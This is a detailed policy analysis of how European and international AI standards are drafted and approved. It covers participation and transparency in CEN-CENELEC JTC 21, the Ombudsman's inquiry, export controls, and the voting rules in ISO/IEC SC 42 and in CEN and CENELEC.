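Headcount is a rough measure of influence, because a company can pay someone to attend every meeting for three years, while a charity's expert may come to one in four. EU funding reduces this difference for the four supported organisations. The European Commission says it gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year in operating grants, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000, and that SBS has received €1.65 million for specific activities. These sums cover all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. The organisations still report difficulty with the length and cost of the process and a shortage of people who understand standardisation.

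The Commission defends a large role for industry on the grounds that drafting needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. That is a good reason to include developers, but a weaker one for letting them predominate when a standard requires a value judgement, such as how much bias is acceptable in a hiring tool. National votes provide some protection, since a working group full of corporate experts cannot adopt its own draft. But this protection depends on the national mirror committees that decide those votes, which also include company representatives.

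### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory had also objected that JTC 21 published neither minutes nor a list of participants. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is one of the WTO's principles for standards and part of CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct. The same code bars participants from revealing others' identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

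In July 2025 the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release the minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. It pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice had treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. CEN and CENELEC are private associations outside her remit, so the inquiry concerned how the Commission supervised them.

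The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so the Court's 2024 ruling on public access does not extend to drafts, minutes and agendas. It said it would have to refuse access to such preparatory material because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because this would exclude the companies that provide AI systems. This is a reasonable objection to a ban on conflicts of interest, but it does not explain why experts could not disclose their employers, as they do at IEEE.

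The Commission also said that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and that about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. It has chosen to have its own staff do the final check of AI standards, instead of the consultants it often uses. In a statement attached to the reply, CEN and CENELEC cited their rule that working documents should stay within the cooperating bodies. They added that anyone could comment during the public enquiry, and that they had done more than usual for AI, including setting up a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

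In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman noted that the Court had not ruled on access to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her decision of 25 November 2026, which found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the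 outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The decision clears the Commission but does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced, and the suggestions are not binding. The Commission does have some leverage, because its standardisation request, M/613, already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved small businesses and civil society. When M/613 expires, the Commission could also use the replacement request to ask them to publish affiliations, although they would be free to refuse.

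### US export controls and Chinese companies

National governments can also affect who works together in a standards body. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send listed organisations anything that US export rules cover, including technical information. An American engineer might therefore have needed a licence to explain an unpublished method in a meeting with Huawei staff. Companies were unsure what the rules allowed, and some held back from standards work that involved Huawei. IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals, but reversed the decision within days, after the department clarified how the rules applied.

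The restriction mainly affected US companies. Huawei could keep proposing text while its US competitors stayed silent, because being on the US Entity List does not remove a Chinese company from China's mirror committee, or its German subsidiary from Germany's.

In June 2020 the US Department of Commerce allowed companies to share certain technology with Huawei for standards work without a licence. In September 2022 it extended the exemption to every organisation on the Entity List, and to software as well as technology. It issued a final rule in July 2024. The exemption covers developing, adopting or applying voluntary standards, including procedures for conformity assessment. It applies to technology and software under the lightest export controls, and to some encryption items for work on cryptographic standards. More sensitive information, such as the design of advanced chips, still needs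 a licence, as do commercial dealings outside the standards work.

The change matters for AI because the Entity List includes several Chinese developers, such as SenseTime and iFlytek, added in 2019, and Zhipu, which makes large language models and was added in January 2025. An American developer can now explain a robustness test to an SC 42 working group that includes a Zhipu engineer, if the details fall within the exempt categories. It still has to check whether the exemption covers an explanation of how its model works, and a cautious legal department may prefer that its engineers say less.

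## Voting at ISO and IEC: one vote for each country

An American engineer may persuade an SC 42 working group to include a robustness test in a draft, but national bodies have to approve the draft before ISO and IEC publish it as an international standard. Each country has one vote, so the US and China each have the same formal weight as Luxembourg.

The 21st edition of the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the procedure. SC 42 previously also had to follow a supplement written for its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, which covers information technology. In a letter to ISO's members, *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, Rossi (2026) announced that a single set of rules would replace the supplements on 5 October 2026.

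### From proposal to publication

A national body can join SC 42 as a participating member (P-member) or an observing member (O-member). P-members must vote and contribute to meetings, while O-members receive the documents and may comment and attend. A national body can join, leave or switch at any time. A P-member that misses a required ballot gets a reminder, and becomes an O-member if it does not reply satisfactorily within four weeks.

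| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Ballot on starting a project, normally 12 weeks | P-members |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | Experts, by consensus |
| Committee | Countries comment on the draft for at least eight weeks | The chair, who judges whether P-members agree |
| Enquiry | 12-week vote on the revised draft | All national bodies in ISO and IEC |
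| Approval | Six-week vote on the final draft | All national bodies in ISO and IEC |
| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish | No further vote |

Countries outside SC 42 can vote at the enquiry and approval stages even if they took no part in the drafting. A draft that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes skips the approval vote. At the approval stage, countries can no longer change the substance of the draft, and they may not make a yes vote conditional on amendments.

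ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, although they can grant one extension of up to a year. Opponents who lack the votes to defeat a text may therefore benefit from delaying it.

### The thresholds

An enquiry draft or final draft passes if it meets both of these conditions:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour;
- no more than one-quarter of all votes cast are negative.

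Only P-members of the responsible committee, here SC 42, count towards the two-thirds condition, while every national body that votes counts towards the one-quarter condition. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are excluded from both. A government that dislikes a standard for political reasons therefore needs its national body to find a technical objection for a negative vote to count.

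A new project needs the support of two-thirds of the P-members that vote. At least five of those in favour must also nominate experts to work on it, or at least four if the committee has 16 or fewer P-members. A negative vote counts only if the country gives a reason, but the secretariat may not judge whether the reason is good.

Two other kinds of document are easier to approve. A technical specification, which may contain requirements, needs the approval of two-thirds of the P-members that vote. A technical report cannot contain requirements and needs only a simple majority. The one-quarter condition does not apply to either, and countries outside the committee have no vote. SC 42 is using technical specifications for some of its safety work, including guidance on the risks of generative AI.

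### A contested vote in SC 42

SC 42 had 49 P-members and 26 O-members in September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). If all 49 P-members vote yes or no on a robustness standard, it needs 33 of them in favour, so 17 negative votes will stop it. Fewer may be enough, depending on how many other countries vote.

| Who votes | Total votes | Negative P-member votes that stop the draft |
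|---|---|---|
| P-members only | 49 | 13 |
| P-members and 10 other countries, all 10 in favour | 59 | 15 |
| P-members and 26 other countries, all 26 in favour | 75 | 17 |

If only the P-members vote, 13 negative votes come to 26.5 per cent and exceed the one-quarter limit. Votes in favour from other countries lower that percentage, but a draft that 17 P-members oppose still fails, because the two-thirds condition counts only P-members' votes.

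*Standards Analysis ICT Sector Luxembourg* (2026), a survey by Luxembourg's national body, ILNAS, counts 34 member countries in CEN and CENELEC. Not all of them are P-members of SC 42. SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, listed 25 P-members for its plenary in May 2026, and 12 of them were CEN or CENELEC countries. If the proportion is the same in SC 42, about 24 of its 49 P-members are CEN or CENELEC countries.

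If those 24 voted alike, they could block any draft but could not pass one that the other 25 all opposed. Even if all 34 CEN and CENELEC countries were P-members, the remaining 15 could stop a draft with their 31 per cent of the votes.

But if enough other countries abstain, a united bloc could win with just under half the committee. If 24 European countries voted in favour, eight others voted against and 17 abstained, the draft would pass with exactly three-quarters of the votes. This is plausible because abstaining satisfies a P-member's duty to vote, and ISO and IEC encourage it where a country has no national consensus or lacks experts on the subject.

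The European countries need not vote alike. Under the Directives, each national body should consult interested parties in its own country, and the weighted voting that CEN and CENELEC use for their own standards does not apply in SC 42. Parallel approval, in which an international and a European body vote on the same draft, gives these countries a common interest in the text, but each can still oppose it.

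A 2007 ballot in JTC 1 is a useful test because the stakes were high and the thresholds were the same. The draft was Office Open XML, the document format Microsoft had developed for its Office software. Only 53 per cent of the P-members' votes were in favour and 26 per cent of all votes were negative, so the draft missed both thresholds. Germany voted yes, France and the UK voted no, and Italy and the Netherlands abstained. After changes to the text, a second count in March 2008 produced 75 per cent in favour and 14 per cent against, and the format became an international standard. Several countries had become P-members shortly before the first ballot, and most of them voted yes. The current rules still allow countries to do this, so the number of P-members on one date is a poor guide to the outcome when someone cares enough to organise for a vote.

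SC 42's growth has made blocking a draft harder. An archived ISO page lists 31 P-members in December 2020, when 11 negative votes would have been enough to defeat a draft under the two-thirds condition. A country that wants to block one now needs six more allies if turnout is high.

### Influence before the vote

SC 42 decides few matters by a count like this. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 34 resolutions as unanimous unless otherwise noted. Countries usually settle or drop their differences beforehand.

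ISO and IEC require consensus before a draft goes to the enquiry vote. They define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part" of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership decides who counts as an important part. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but it can record the objection and proceed. If consensus on a revised draft is in doubt, a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting may be enough. An objector can appeal, and any two P-members who disagree with the decision to advance a draft can force a discussion at a meeting.

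Proposing a project gives a country an earlier advantage. The proposer nominates the project leader and is supposed to supply a first draft or at least an outline, so others begin by reacting to its text. National bodies can propose projects, and so can organisations with the highest class of liaison status. On ISO's list for SC 42, that class includes the European Commission, ETUC, Small Business Standards and the OECD. SC 42 has already accepted a project proposed by the OECD. These organisations have no vote, but the committee must treat their comments like those of a country.

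Four posts matter most during drafting:

- The **secretariat** is a national body that runs the committee's administration. It prepares drafts and agendas, handles comments and nominates the chair.
- The **chair** runs the meetings and judges consensus.
- A **convenor** leads a working group. The committee appoints convenors for up to three years at a time, with no limit on reappointment.
- A project **editor** keeps the text, following the group's instructions.

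All four must set aside their national positions, and the chair has no vote. They still have a good deal of discretion over timing and wording, and they hear about problems before most delegates do.

The US holds the two most senior posts in SC 42. ANSI has held the secretariat since the committee began, and Wael Diab, an American, has been the committee's only chair. His term ends in 2027. The new rules limit a chair to nine years in total, so ANSI will have to nominate a successor. Two-thirds of the P-members voting in JTC 1 must approve the nominee. ISO and IEC encourage secretariats to consider candidates from other countries but do not require it. ANSI also runs the secretariat of JTC 1.

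The 2025 business plan names the officers of SC 42 and of the working groups it leads, including those it shares with other committees:

| Country | Posts | Responsibilities |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | Chair, secretariat, data, financial systems (for the partner committee) |
| Ireland | 4 | Foundational standards, trustworthiness (convenor and secretary), financial systems |
| Japan | 3 | Use cases (convenor and secretary), health |
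| United Kingdom | 2 | Testing (for SC 42 and for the partner committee) |
| China | 1 | Computational approaches |
| France | 1 | Natural language processing |
| Italy | 1 | Functional safety |
| Switzerland | 1 | Conformity assessment |
| Australia | 1 | Conformity assessment (for the partner committee) |
| South Africa | 1 | Natural language processing (for the partner committee) |

Ireland has four posts, as many as the US, and three people fill them. The posts include those for the working groups on management systems and trustworthiness, two of the subjects closest to AI safety. In a committee with more than 800 experts, a small country can evidently gain a lot of responsibility by supplying a few who are willing to do the work.

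### Is Europe over-represented?

Americans have complained for decades, in many fields besides AI, that the EU is a single market with 27 votes, while the US, with an economy of comparable size, has one. CEN and CENELEC members can also discuss a subject in Europe before they meet everyone else at ISO.

Posts and projects in SC 42 give this some support. CEN and CENELEC countries hold nine of the 19 posts, close to their estimated share of the P-members. Their share was larger among the 11 projects whose editors SC 42 reappointed in October 2020. Four of these projects had editors from the UK, two from Germany, two from France, and one each from China, India and Japan (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The eight with European editors included the standards on terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks.

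Survey evidence on standards in general points in the same direction. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed American and European manufacturers for their book *The New Global Rulers* (2011). European firms reported learning of proposed international standards earlier than American firms did, and having more success in influencing them. Büthe and Mattli attribute this mainly to how standards work is organised. A European firm typically works through one national body with a clear route into ISO and IEC, whereas American standards work is divided among many competing organisations. This explanation does not depend on Europeans voting as a bloc. However, firms may misjudge their own influence, and the survey predates SC 42.

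The best reply to the complaint is that European countries have different industries and often disagree, as they did over Microsoft's format. An editor's country also doesn't establish whose interests the editor serves, since American companies with European offices can work through the national bodies there. European countries together have enough votes to make a text they oppose very hard to pass, which probably affects what others propose, but there is little sign that they vote as a bloc.

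### Is China gaining control?

China's government wants a larger role in international standards, and US officials have treated this as a strategic concern. Across ISO, China took on many more committee secretariats during the 2010s, although at the start of the 2020s it still held fewer than Germany or the US. Those who share the concern argue that votes are the wrong measure of influence, because a country with one vote can still propose many projects, supply the first drafts and send enough experts to see them through.

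In SC 42, China has led the work on computational approaches from the beginning, first in a study group and then in Working Group 5. The group's projects include ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring performance in tasks such as classification. A laboratory could use that standard to measure how accurately a recruitment tool sorts applicants, so the subject matters more for safety than the group's name suggests. The group also works on training efficiency and smaller models, and its long-term plan includes a possible project related to artificial general intelligence.

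But China's formal position in the committee has not grown. It once supplied the convenor and secretary of Working Group 5 and the secretary of the group on use cases. By 2025 it supplied only the convenor of Working Group 5. Its one project in the 2020 list of editors was a technical report on computational approaches, and technical reports by definition contain no requirements. A Chinese proposal for a full standard needs experts from at least four other P-members, and then two-thirds of the P-members' votes at each formal ballot.

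None of these counts measures influence directly. A national body has to pay for a secretariat, so the number it holds may reflect its budget as much as its success. A better study would compare each country's proposals and comments with the published text, but ISO and IEC circulate most of that material only to participants. On the available evidence, the claim that China controls SC 42 is weak, while European countries have had a large share of the drafting. The US has kept the chair and the secretariat throughout, which people who make either complaint tend to leave out.

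## Voting in CEN and CENELEC: country weights and the separate EEA count

Germany and Luxembourg have one vote each in SC 42, but when CEN votes on a JTC 21 standard, Germany's vote carries about 123 times as much weight as Luxembourg's, because CEN takes account of population as well as the number of countries. CEN and CENELEC also count the EEA countries' votes separately on anything the European Commission has requested, including the AI Act standards. National bodies from the UK, Türkiye and three other non-EEA countries can vote on those standards too, but cannot block them.

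### The thresholds

The same 34 countries belong to both organisations. In each, a European standard needs a majority of the countries that vote and a larger majority by weight. CEN-CENELEC set these figures in their rules of January 2026:

| | CEN | CENELEC |
|---|---|---|
| Countries in favour | At least 55% of votes cast | More than half of votes cast |
| Weight in favour | At least 65% of the population of the countries voting | At least 71% of the weighted votes cast |
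| Source of the weights | World Bank population figures | A fixed table, from 3 to 29 votes |

An abstention does not count as a vote, so it drops out of both calculations.

CEN's system favours large countries far more than CENELEC's does:

| Country | Class | Share of CEN population | CENELEC votes (of 412) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | Red | 13.6% | 29 (7.0%) |
| Germany | Blue | 13.3% | 29 (7.0%) |
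| UK | Yellow | 11.0% | 29 (7.0%) |
| France | Blue | 10.9% | 29 (7.0%) |
| Netherlands | Blue | 2.9% | 13 (3.2%) |
| Ireland | Blue | 0.9% | 7 (1.7%) |
| Luxembourg | Blue | 0.1% | 4 (1.0%) |

Both systems resemble the EU's. The Council of the EU, where member states vote on legislation, also requires 55 per cent of countries and 65 per cent of the population. CENELEC gives EU countries the weights the Council used earlier, under the Treaty of Nice.

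Members vote on a draft during the 12-week enquiry and again in an eight-week formal vote on the final text. The committee may skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive and no comment leads to a technical change.

Under CEN's guidance page *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a national body should vote according to the balance of opinion among interested parties in its country, not tactically. It should abstain if those parties cannot agree or nobody has the expertise. A body that voted yes at the enquiry should vote yes again at the formal vote unless the draft has changed substantially or the Commission's consultant has assessed it negatively. If an inconsistent vote defeats a standard, the committee's secretary contacts the national body to discuss changing its vote. If a government turns against an AI standard late in the process, its national body may therefore be reluctant to oppose the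 standard.

### Two counts for mandated work

Of the 34 members, 29 are Blue-type (EEA) members. For mandated work, CEN and CENELEC count the votes of all members and also those of Blue-type members alone. Each count applies both thresholds. There are four possible outcomes:

| All members | Blue-type members | Result | Who must adopt the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Approved | All members |
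| Fail | Pass | Approved | Blue-type members, and any others that voted in favour |
| Pass | Fail | "Pending" | All members, if it is eventually approved |
| Fail | Fail | Rejected | Nobody |

According to CEN's *Voting policy*, the committee that wrote a pending draft should discuss it within two weeks and advise the technical board, on which every country has one delegate. The board considers the matter within another two weeks and tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, its Blue-type members decide by weighted vote. If the result is pending at the enquiry stage, the committee can instead address the objections with the other comments and wait for the formal vote.

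The double count also applies when the technical boards decide whether to accept a standardisation request, and when members vote on new projects under that request. The non-EEA countries therefore cannot stop CEN and CENELEC from accepting an AI request that the EEA countries want.

For standards that the Commission has not requested, CEN and CENELEC count all members' votes first and count the EEA members' votes separately (the Blue-type count) only if the draft fails. Non-EEA countries cannot block these standards either, but they can help pass one against the wishes of the EEA countries, because a draft that passes the full count needs no further approval. The systematic double count removes that possibility for standards the Commission has requested.

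### The 2022 amendment

The double count implements the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022), which amended the EU's general law on standardisation. For work that the Commission requests, it reserves three kinds of decision to representatives of national standards bodies:

- accepting or refusing the request;
- accepting the new projects needed to fulfil it;
- adopting, revising or withdrawing the resulting standards.

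The Commission may send requests only to organisations that follow this rule.

The main concern was ETSI, where companies that contribute more can have more votes. In its standardisation strategy of February 2022, the Commission complained that some multinationals had acquired more votes than the bodies that represent all the interested parties. Non-European companies' votes were a particular worry. The amendment does not mention ETSI or companies. In its preamble, Parliament and Council welcome cooperation with international stakeholders, but insist that decisions on requested standards take account of the EU's interests, policy objectives and values. They consider national bodies "best placed" to ensure this.

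Critics in industry objected that ETSI owed its success in mobile telephony to the companies that build the networks, and that national bodies had less expertise. Some people, especially in the US, also worried that the EU was closing an open process to foreign participants and giving other governments an excuse to do the same. The point about expertise is weaker than it looks, because companies can still draft the standards and national bodies only decide whether to adopt them. The point about foreign participants is more serious, since the EU wanted its own interests to prevail. Neither has much bearing on AI, because the Commission sent its AI requests to CEN and CENELEC, where companies already had no vote.

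National bodies already took the decisions in CEN and CENELEC, but five of those bodies came from outside the EEA. Parliament and Council did not want to exclude these five, but wrote in the preamble that their participation should not prevent a decision that the national bodies of the EEA countries support. In a notice to their committees, CEN-CENELEC (2023) interpreted the amendment as reserving the decisions to Blue-type members. Their technical boards agreed unanimously on how to implement it "while keeping all Members deeply involved", and the new rules took effect on 10 July 2023. The non-EEA members thus accepted less influence, though they had little choice if they wanted CEN and CENELEC to keep receiving the Commission's requests.

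The underlying law may soon change again. KAN, which represents German occupational safety interests in standardisation, reports in *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* that the Commission planned to propose a revision at the end of the third quarter of 2026.

### How the counts work out

Suppose JTC 21 has finished a robustness standard for the AI Act and all 34 members vote either yes or no. The percentages below are the weighted shares of the vote in favour. The number of countries in favour is well above the threshold in every case.

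| Countries against | Rules | All members | Blue-type members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, UK, Türkiye | CEN | 62.1% | 81.7% | Approved; the UK and Türkiye are not bound |
| Germany, UK, Türkiye | CENELEC | 78.9% | 91.3% | Approved; all are bound |
| Germany, France, Netherlands | CEN | 72.9% | 62.7% | Pending |
| Germany, France, Netherlands | CENELEC | 82.8% | 78.7% | Approved; all are bound |
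| UK | CEN | 89.0% | 100% | Approved; all are bound |

If Germany, the UK and Türkiye oppose the draft under CEN's rules, it fails the full count by about three percentage points. It passes easily in the separate count of EEA members, where Germany is the only opponent. Germany must then adopt the standard despite voting against it, but the UK and Türkiye need not. Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia must adopt it because they voted in favour.

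Under CENELEC's rules, the same three countries have only 87 of the 412 weighted votes. The draft and the countries' opinions are unchanged, but the draft now passes both counts, and the UK and Türkiye have to adopt it.

Germany, France and the Netherlands have 37.3 per cent of the Blue-type countries' population, which is enough to keep a draft from passing in CEN. If they repeat their votes in the technical board, the draft presumably fails. They can therefore block a standard that supports the AI Act, although they could not have blocked the Act itself, because a blocking minority in the Council of the EU must include at least four countries. They cannot block a standard in CENELEC, where no three countries have enough weight to defeat a draft in the Blue-type count.

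The British position is simpler when no other country objects. BSI loses the vote and must publish the standard in the UK.

### What a non-EEA vote is worth

Non-EEA members cannot block mandated work. The five non-EEA countries together have 27.4 per cent of the population in CEN, so they cannot make a draft fail even the full count on their own. If a large EEA country votes with them, the draft can fail that count, but it still passes unless it also fails the separate EEA count.

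A negative vote can still release a non-EEA country from the duty to adopt the standard if enough others vote the same way. In CEN, the countries voting against must together have more than 35 per cent of the population. If the UK, Türkiye and Italy vote against a draft, they have 34.0 per cent, and all three must adopt it. If France votes against it instead of Italy, the opponents have 35.5 per cent, and the UK and Türkiye do not have to adopt it.

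The five non-EEA countries' votes in favour can also matter, because they keep a draft pending when Germany, France and the Netherlands oppose it. If all five abstained, the draft would fail both counts and the technical board would have nothing to settle. Their support can therefore gain time for a compromise, although the Blue-type members make the final decision.

An abstention can also change the result. If only Germany and France oppose a draft in CEN, 66.7 per cent of the Blue-type population is in favour and the draft passes. If Poland abstains instead of voting in favour, the share falls to 63.8 per cent and the draft becomes pending. CEN advises members to abstain when they have no national consensus, but here Poland's abstention has the same effect on the result as a no vote.

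### Why CEN's rules apply to JTC 21

JTC 21 belongs to both CEN and CENELEC, but only one of them leads each project and conducts the enquiry and formal vote under its own rules. Since January 2026, the lead has depended on which organisation's member holds the committee's secretariat. The Danish national body, DS, holds JTC 21's secretariat.

CEN leads at least two of the standards requested for the AI Act. The quality management draft, reproduced with CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went to CEN members for enquiry in October 2025. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), followed in May 2026. CEN probably leads the other requested standards too, because they come from the same committee.

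The AI Act standards thus fall under the system that gives Germany and France more weight. Under this system, if the UK and Türkiye both vote against a draft, opposition from one large EEA country is enough to free them from having to adopt the standard. Because CEN has the lead, DIN rather than DKE casts Germany's vote, though in its guidance for joint committees CEN asks members to consult all the mirror committees involved first.

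JTC 21 can move a project to CENELEC by a simple majority, with one vote for each country. It should base the decision on the project's content, for example whether it mainly concerns electrical equipment. But a majority could in principle use the move to overcome opposition from Germany, France and the Netherlands, or to make a standard binding on the UK and Türkiye. Those three EEA countries would presumably resist, and they have enough allies and expertise to make the committee's work difficult. The Danish secretariat is enough to explain why CEN leads, and there is no sign that votes influenced the choice.

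### The duty to implement

Once CEN or CENELEC has approved a European standard, every member bound by the result must make it a national standard, normally within six months of receiving the final text. The member can do this by publishing the text or by announcing that it has endorsed the standard. It must also withdraw any conflicting national standard.

The formal vote on EN 18286, the quality management standard, closed on 11 June 2026. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced the British edition, BS EN 18286:2026, six weeks later. BSI prematurely said that the standard already provided a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the presumption to 14 October, after the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal.

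BSI also said that British experts had led the standard's development together with experts from EU countries. BSI has an interest in presenting its role favourably, but the claim is plausible because working groups do not use voting weights.

A national edition must have the same technical content as the European standard, so the national body cannot add or drop a test. If the standard allows a choice of methods, the national body must leave that choice to the user. Country D from the earlier example, which added a hidden-text test to an international standard, could not add one to a European standard if it belonged to CEN. It would first have to persuade the other members to revise the standard.

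The duty to withdraw conflicting standards extends to national editions of ISO and IEC texts, so members must withdraw their edition of an ISO standard if a European AI standard has the same scope but incompatible requirements. A vote that makes European requirements uniform can therefore move them away from those in the US or China. EN 18286 has not led to such a withdrawal, at least in the UK. BSI presents it alongside BS ISO/IEC 42001, its edition of the international standard on AI management, and describes the two as aligned. They can coexist because the international standard covers an organisation's management of AI in general, whereas EN 18286 covers what the AI Act requires of providers of high-risk systems.

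### Standstill

Under a rule called standstill, all CEN and CENELEC members promise not to do anything that could prejudice a European standard, such as publishing their own standard while the others are still drafting. For mandated work, standstill starts no later than when the technical board agrees in principle to the project, and it lasts until the European standard is withdrawn or the board releases the members. While a European standard is in force, no member may publish a new national standard that contradicts or changes its provisions or adds requirements within its scope.

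Standstill covers individual projects, not whole subjects. If JTC 21 is writing a robustness standard for high-risk systems, BSI can still publish a standard on a subject outside that project's scope, such as the energy use of data centres. A committee can register an idea as a preliminary item for up to three years. CENELEC's *Proposal for new work* describes these items as merely a "register of things to do". They do not trigger standstill, so a committee cannot reserve a subject by listing it.

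There are a few exceptions. A member may:

- issue a national draft for public comment as a contribution to the European or international work;
- publish a national standard it had already approved, within three months of the start of standstill;
- adopt a published ISO or IEC standard without changes, after telling the technical board, if no European standard exists yet.

The exception for ISO and IEC standards helps international coherence somewhat, because a national body can give domestic companies an international AI standard to use while Europe is still drafting its own. If the vote on the European standard binds that body, it must still adopt the standard later and withdraw the international one if the two conflict.

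For anything else, a member needs permission from the technical board, which has up to five months to decide. A member that discovers an urgent health or safety problem must propose an amendment to the European standard, a process that should take no more than four months. This may be quick for a standards body, but it is slow for AI, where a developer can release a new model and users can find a serious weakness in it within weeks.

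A non-EEA country that voted against a standard may be free not to adopt it, but the standstill clause has no matching exemption. Read literally, the clause stops BSI from publishing a rival standard even when BSI need not adopt the European one, unless the technical board releases BSI from the standstill. The UK would then have neither the European standard nor a new one of its own on the subject, though it could keep any existing national standard.

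Standstill binds national standards bodies, but it does not stop a government from passing a law or a company from publishing its own test. A regulator in a member country can still require the hidden-text test if national law and, within the EU, EU law allow it.

### National deviations

A national standards body can ask for an *A-deviation*, a recorded change to a European standard for its country, when a national regulation that it has no power to alter prevents it from applying part of the standard. Disagreement with the standard's content is not a valid reason. The body must cite the exact legal requirement and make its final request by the end of the enquiry. Members must also do what they can to have the legal obstacle removed.

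CEN and CENELEC treat permanent differences between countries, such as climate or how electrical systems are earthed, as *special national conditions*. Such conditions are unlikely to matter much for software. A country's language or legal tradition might affect how a recruitment tool performs, but a general AI standard can usually accommodate such differences without an exception for one country.

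Within the EU, A-deviations offer little room for separate AI requirements. The Commission has argued since 1982, based on a judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, that products covered by EU legislation do not have to comply with them. To keep out a product that meets the European standard, an EU country would therefore have to use the safeguard procedure in the relevant EU law rather than rely on a national deviation recorded in the standard. That legislation no longer applies in Great Britain, so a future UK AI law could give BSI grounds for an A-deviation with practical effect there.

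## The Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements

When CEN or CENELEC approves a standard that conflicts with an ISO or IEC text, its members have to withdraw their national editions of the international text. The Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN and the Frankfurt Agreement between IEC and CENELEC make such conflicts rarer. Both give priority to international work and allow parallel approval.

### What each agreement covers

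ISO and CEN signed the Vienna Agreement in 1991 and revised it in 2001. *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement and the different cooperation modalities* (2026), a set of CEN and ISO training slides on the latest guidelines, describes identical standards as "the highest goal". ISO leadership is preferred for joint projects. In return, ISO accepts that CEN has its own needs, including standards that support EU law. Either body may proceed separately if cooperation does not produce the expected result.

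IEC and CENELEC concluded the Lugano Agreement in 1991, revised it as the Dresden Agreement in 1996, and signed the Frankfurt Agreement in October 2016. Under the text published by CENELEC (2016), CENELEC normally offers IEC its new projects and hands over those that IEC accepts. If IEC then falls behind the agreed schedule, CENELEC can finish the work itself. CENELEC also offers IEC its published homegrown standards for possible conversion into international ones. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety organisation, noted that the 2016 revision also dropped the requirement for five CENELEC members to approve a new European project and allowed a member to appeal against publication even after a positive vote.

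Parallel voting in Europe is the default under the Frankfurt Agreement but not under the Vienna Agreement. Under Frankfurt, CENELEC also votes on every IEC draft standard that reaches the enquiry or final vote, unless its technical board has exempted the draft. Under Vienna, ISO and CEN must each open a project and agree to run the two together.

Both agreements cover SC 42's standards, because SC 42 belongs to ISO and IEC jointly. But CENELEC's *European Standards (EN IEC)* permanently exempts texts from SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, from the automatic parallel vote, so Europe has to opt in each time for AI. In August 2024, JTC 21's project list, circulated by ETUC, contained seven projects in parallel with SC 42, all led by ISO. JTC 21 had declined to jointly develop two others, on risk management and trustworthiness. In *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations*,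 the committee's chair, Hallensleben (2025), described its approach as adopting international texts "wherever possible", with or without changes, and making "judicious use" of parallel development.

### Four routes to a European standard

| Route | Who drafts | Who comments | Whose votes decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of a published international standard | Nobody; the text is finished | European members | European members |
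| Parallel approval, international lead | ISO or IEC committee | Members of both bodies | International and European members, in separate ballots |
| Parallel approval, European lead | CEN committee | Members of both bodies | International and European members, in separate ballots |
| Common modifications | CENELEC committee | CENELEC members | CENELEC members |

To adopt a published ISO standard, CEN members first vote on opening a project. They then hold an enquiry vote on the text and, if it passes, skip the formal vote. A new CEN project usually needs five members willing to take part, but adopting an ISO standard unchanged does not. If the Europeans want a change, CEN and ISO recommend revising the standard jointly. If that is impossible, CEN may publish a modified version, which must explain the changes and carry a different number. ISO can adopt a finished CEN standard in much the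 same way, with an enquiry vote of its own members.

When ISO leads a parallel project, its committee drafts the text under ISO's rules. The CEN committee receives early drafts, can comment on them, and can send up to four representatives to meetings as observers. The enquiry runs for 12 weeks in both bodies. A country that belongs to both, such as Germany, votes once in each. The ISO committee handles the comments from both bodies. If a final vote is necessary, it lasts eight weeks in each.

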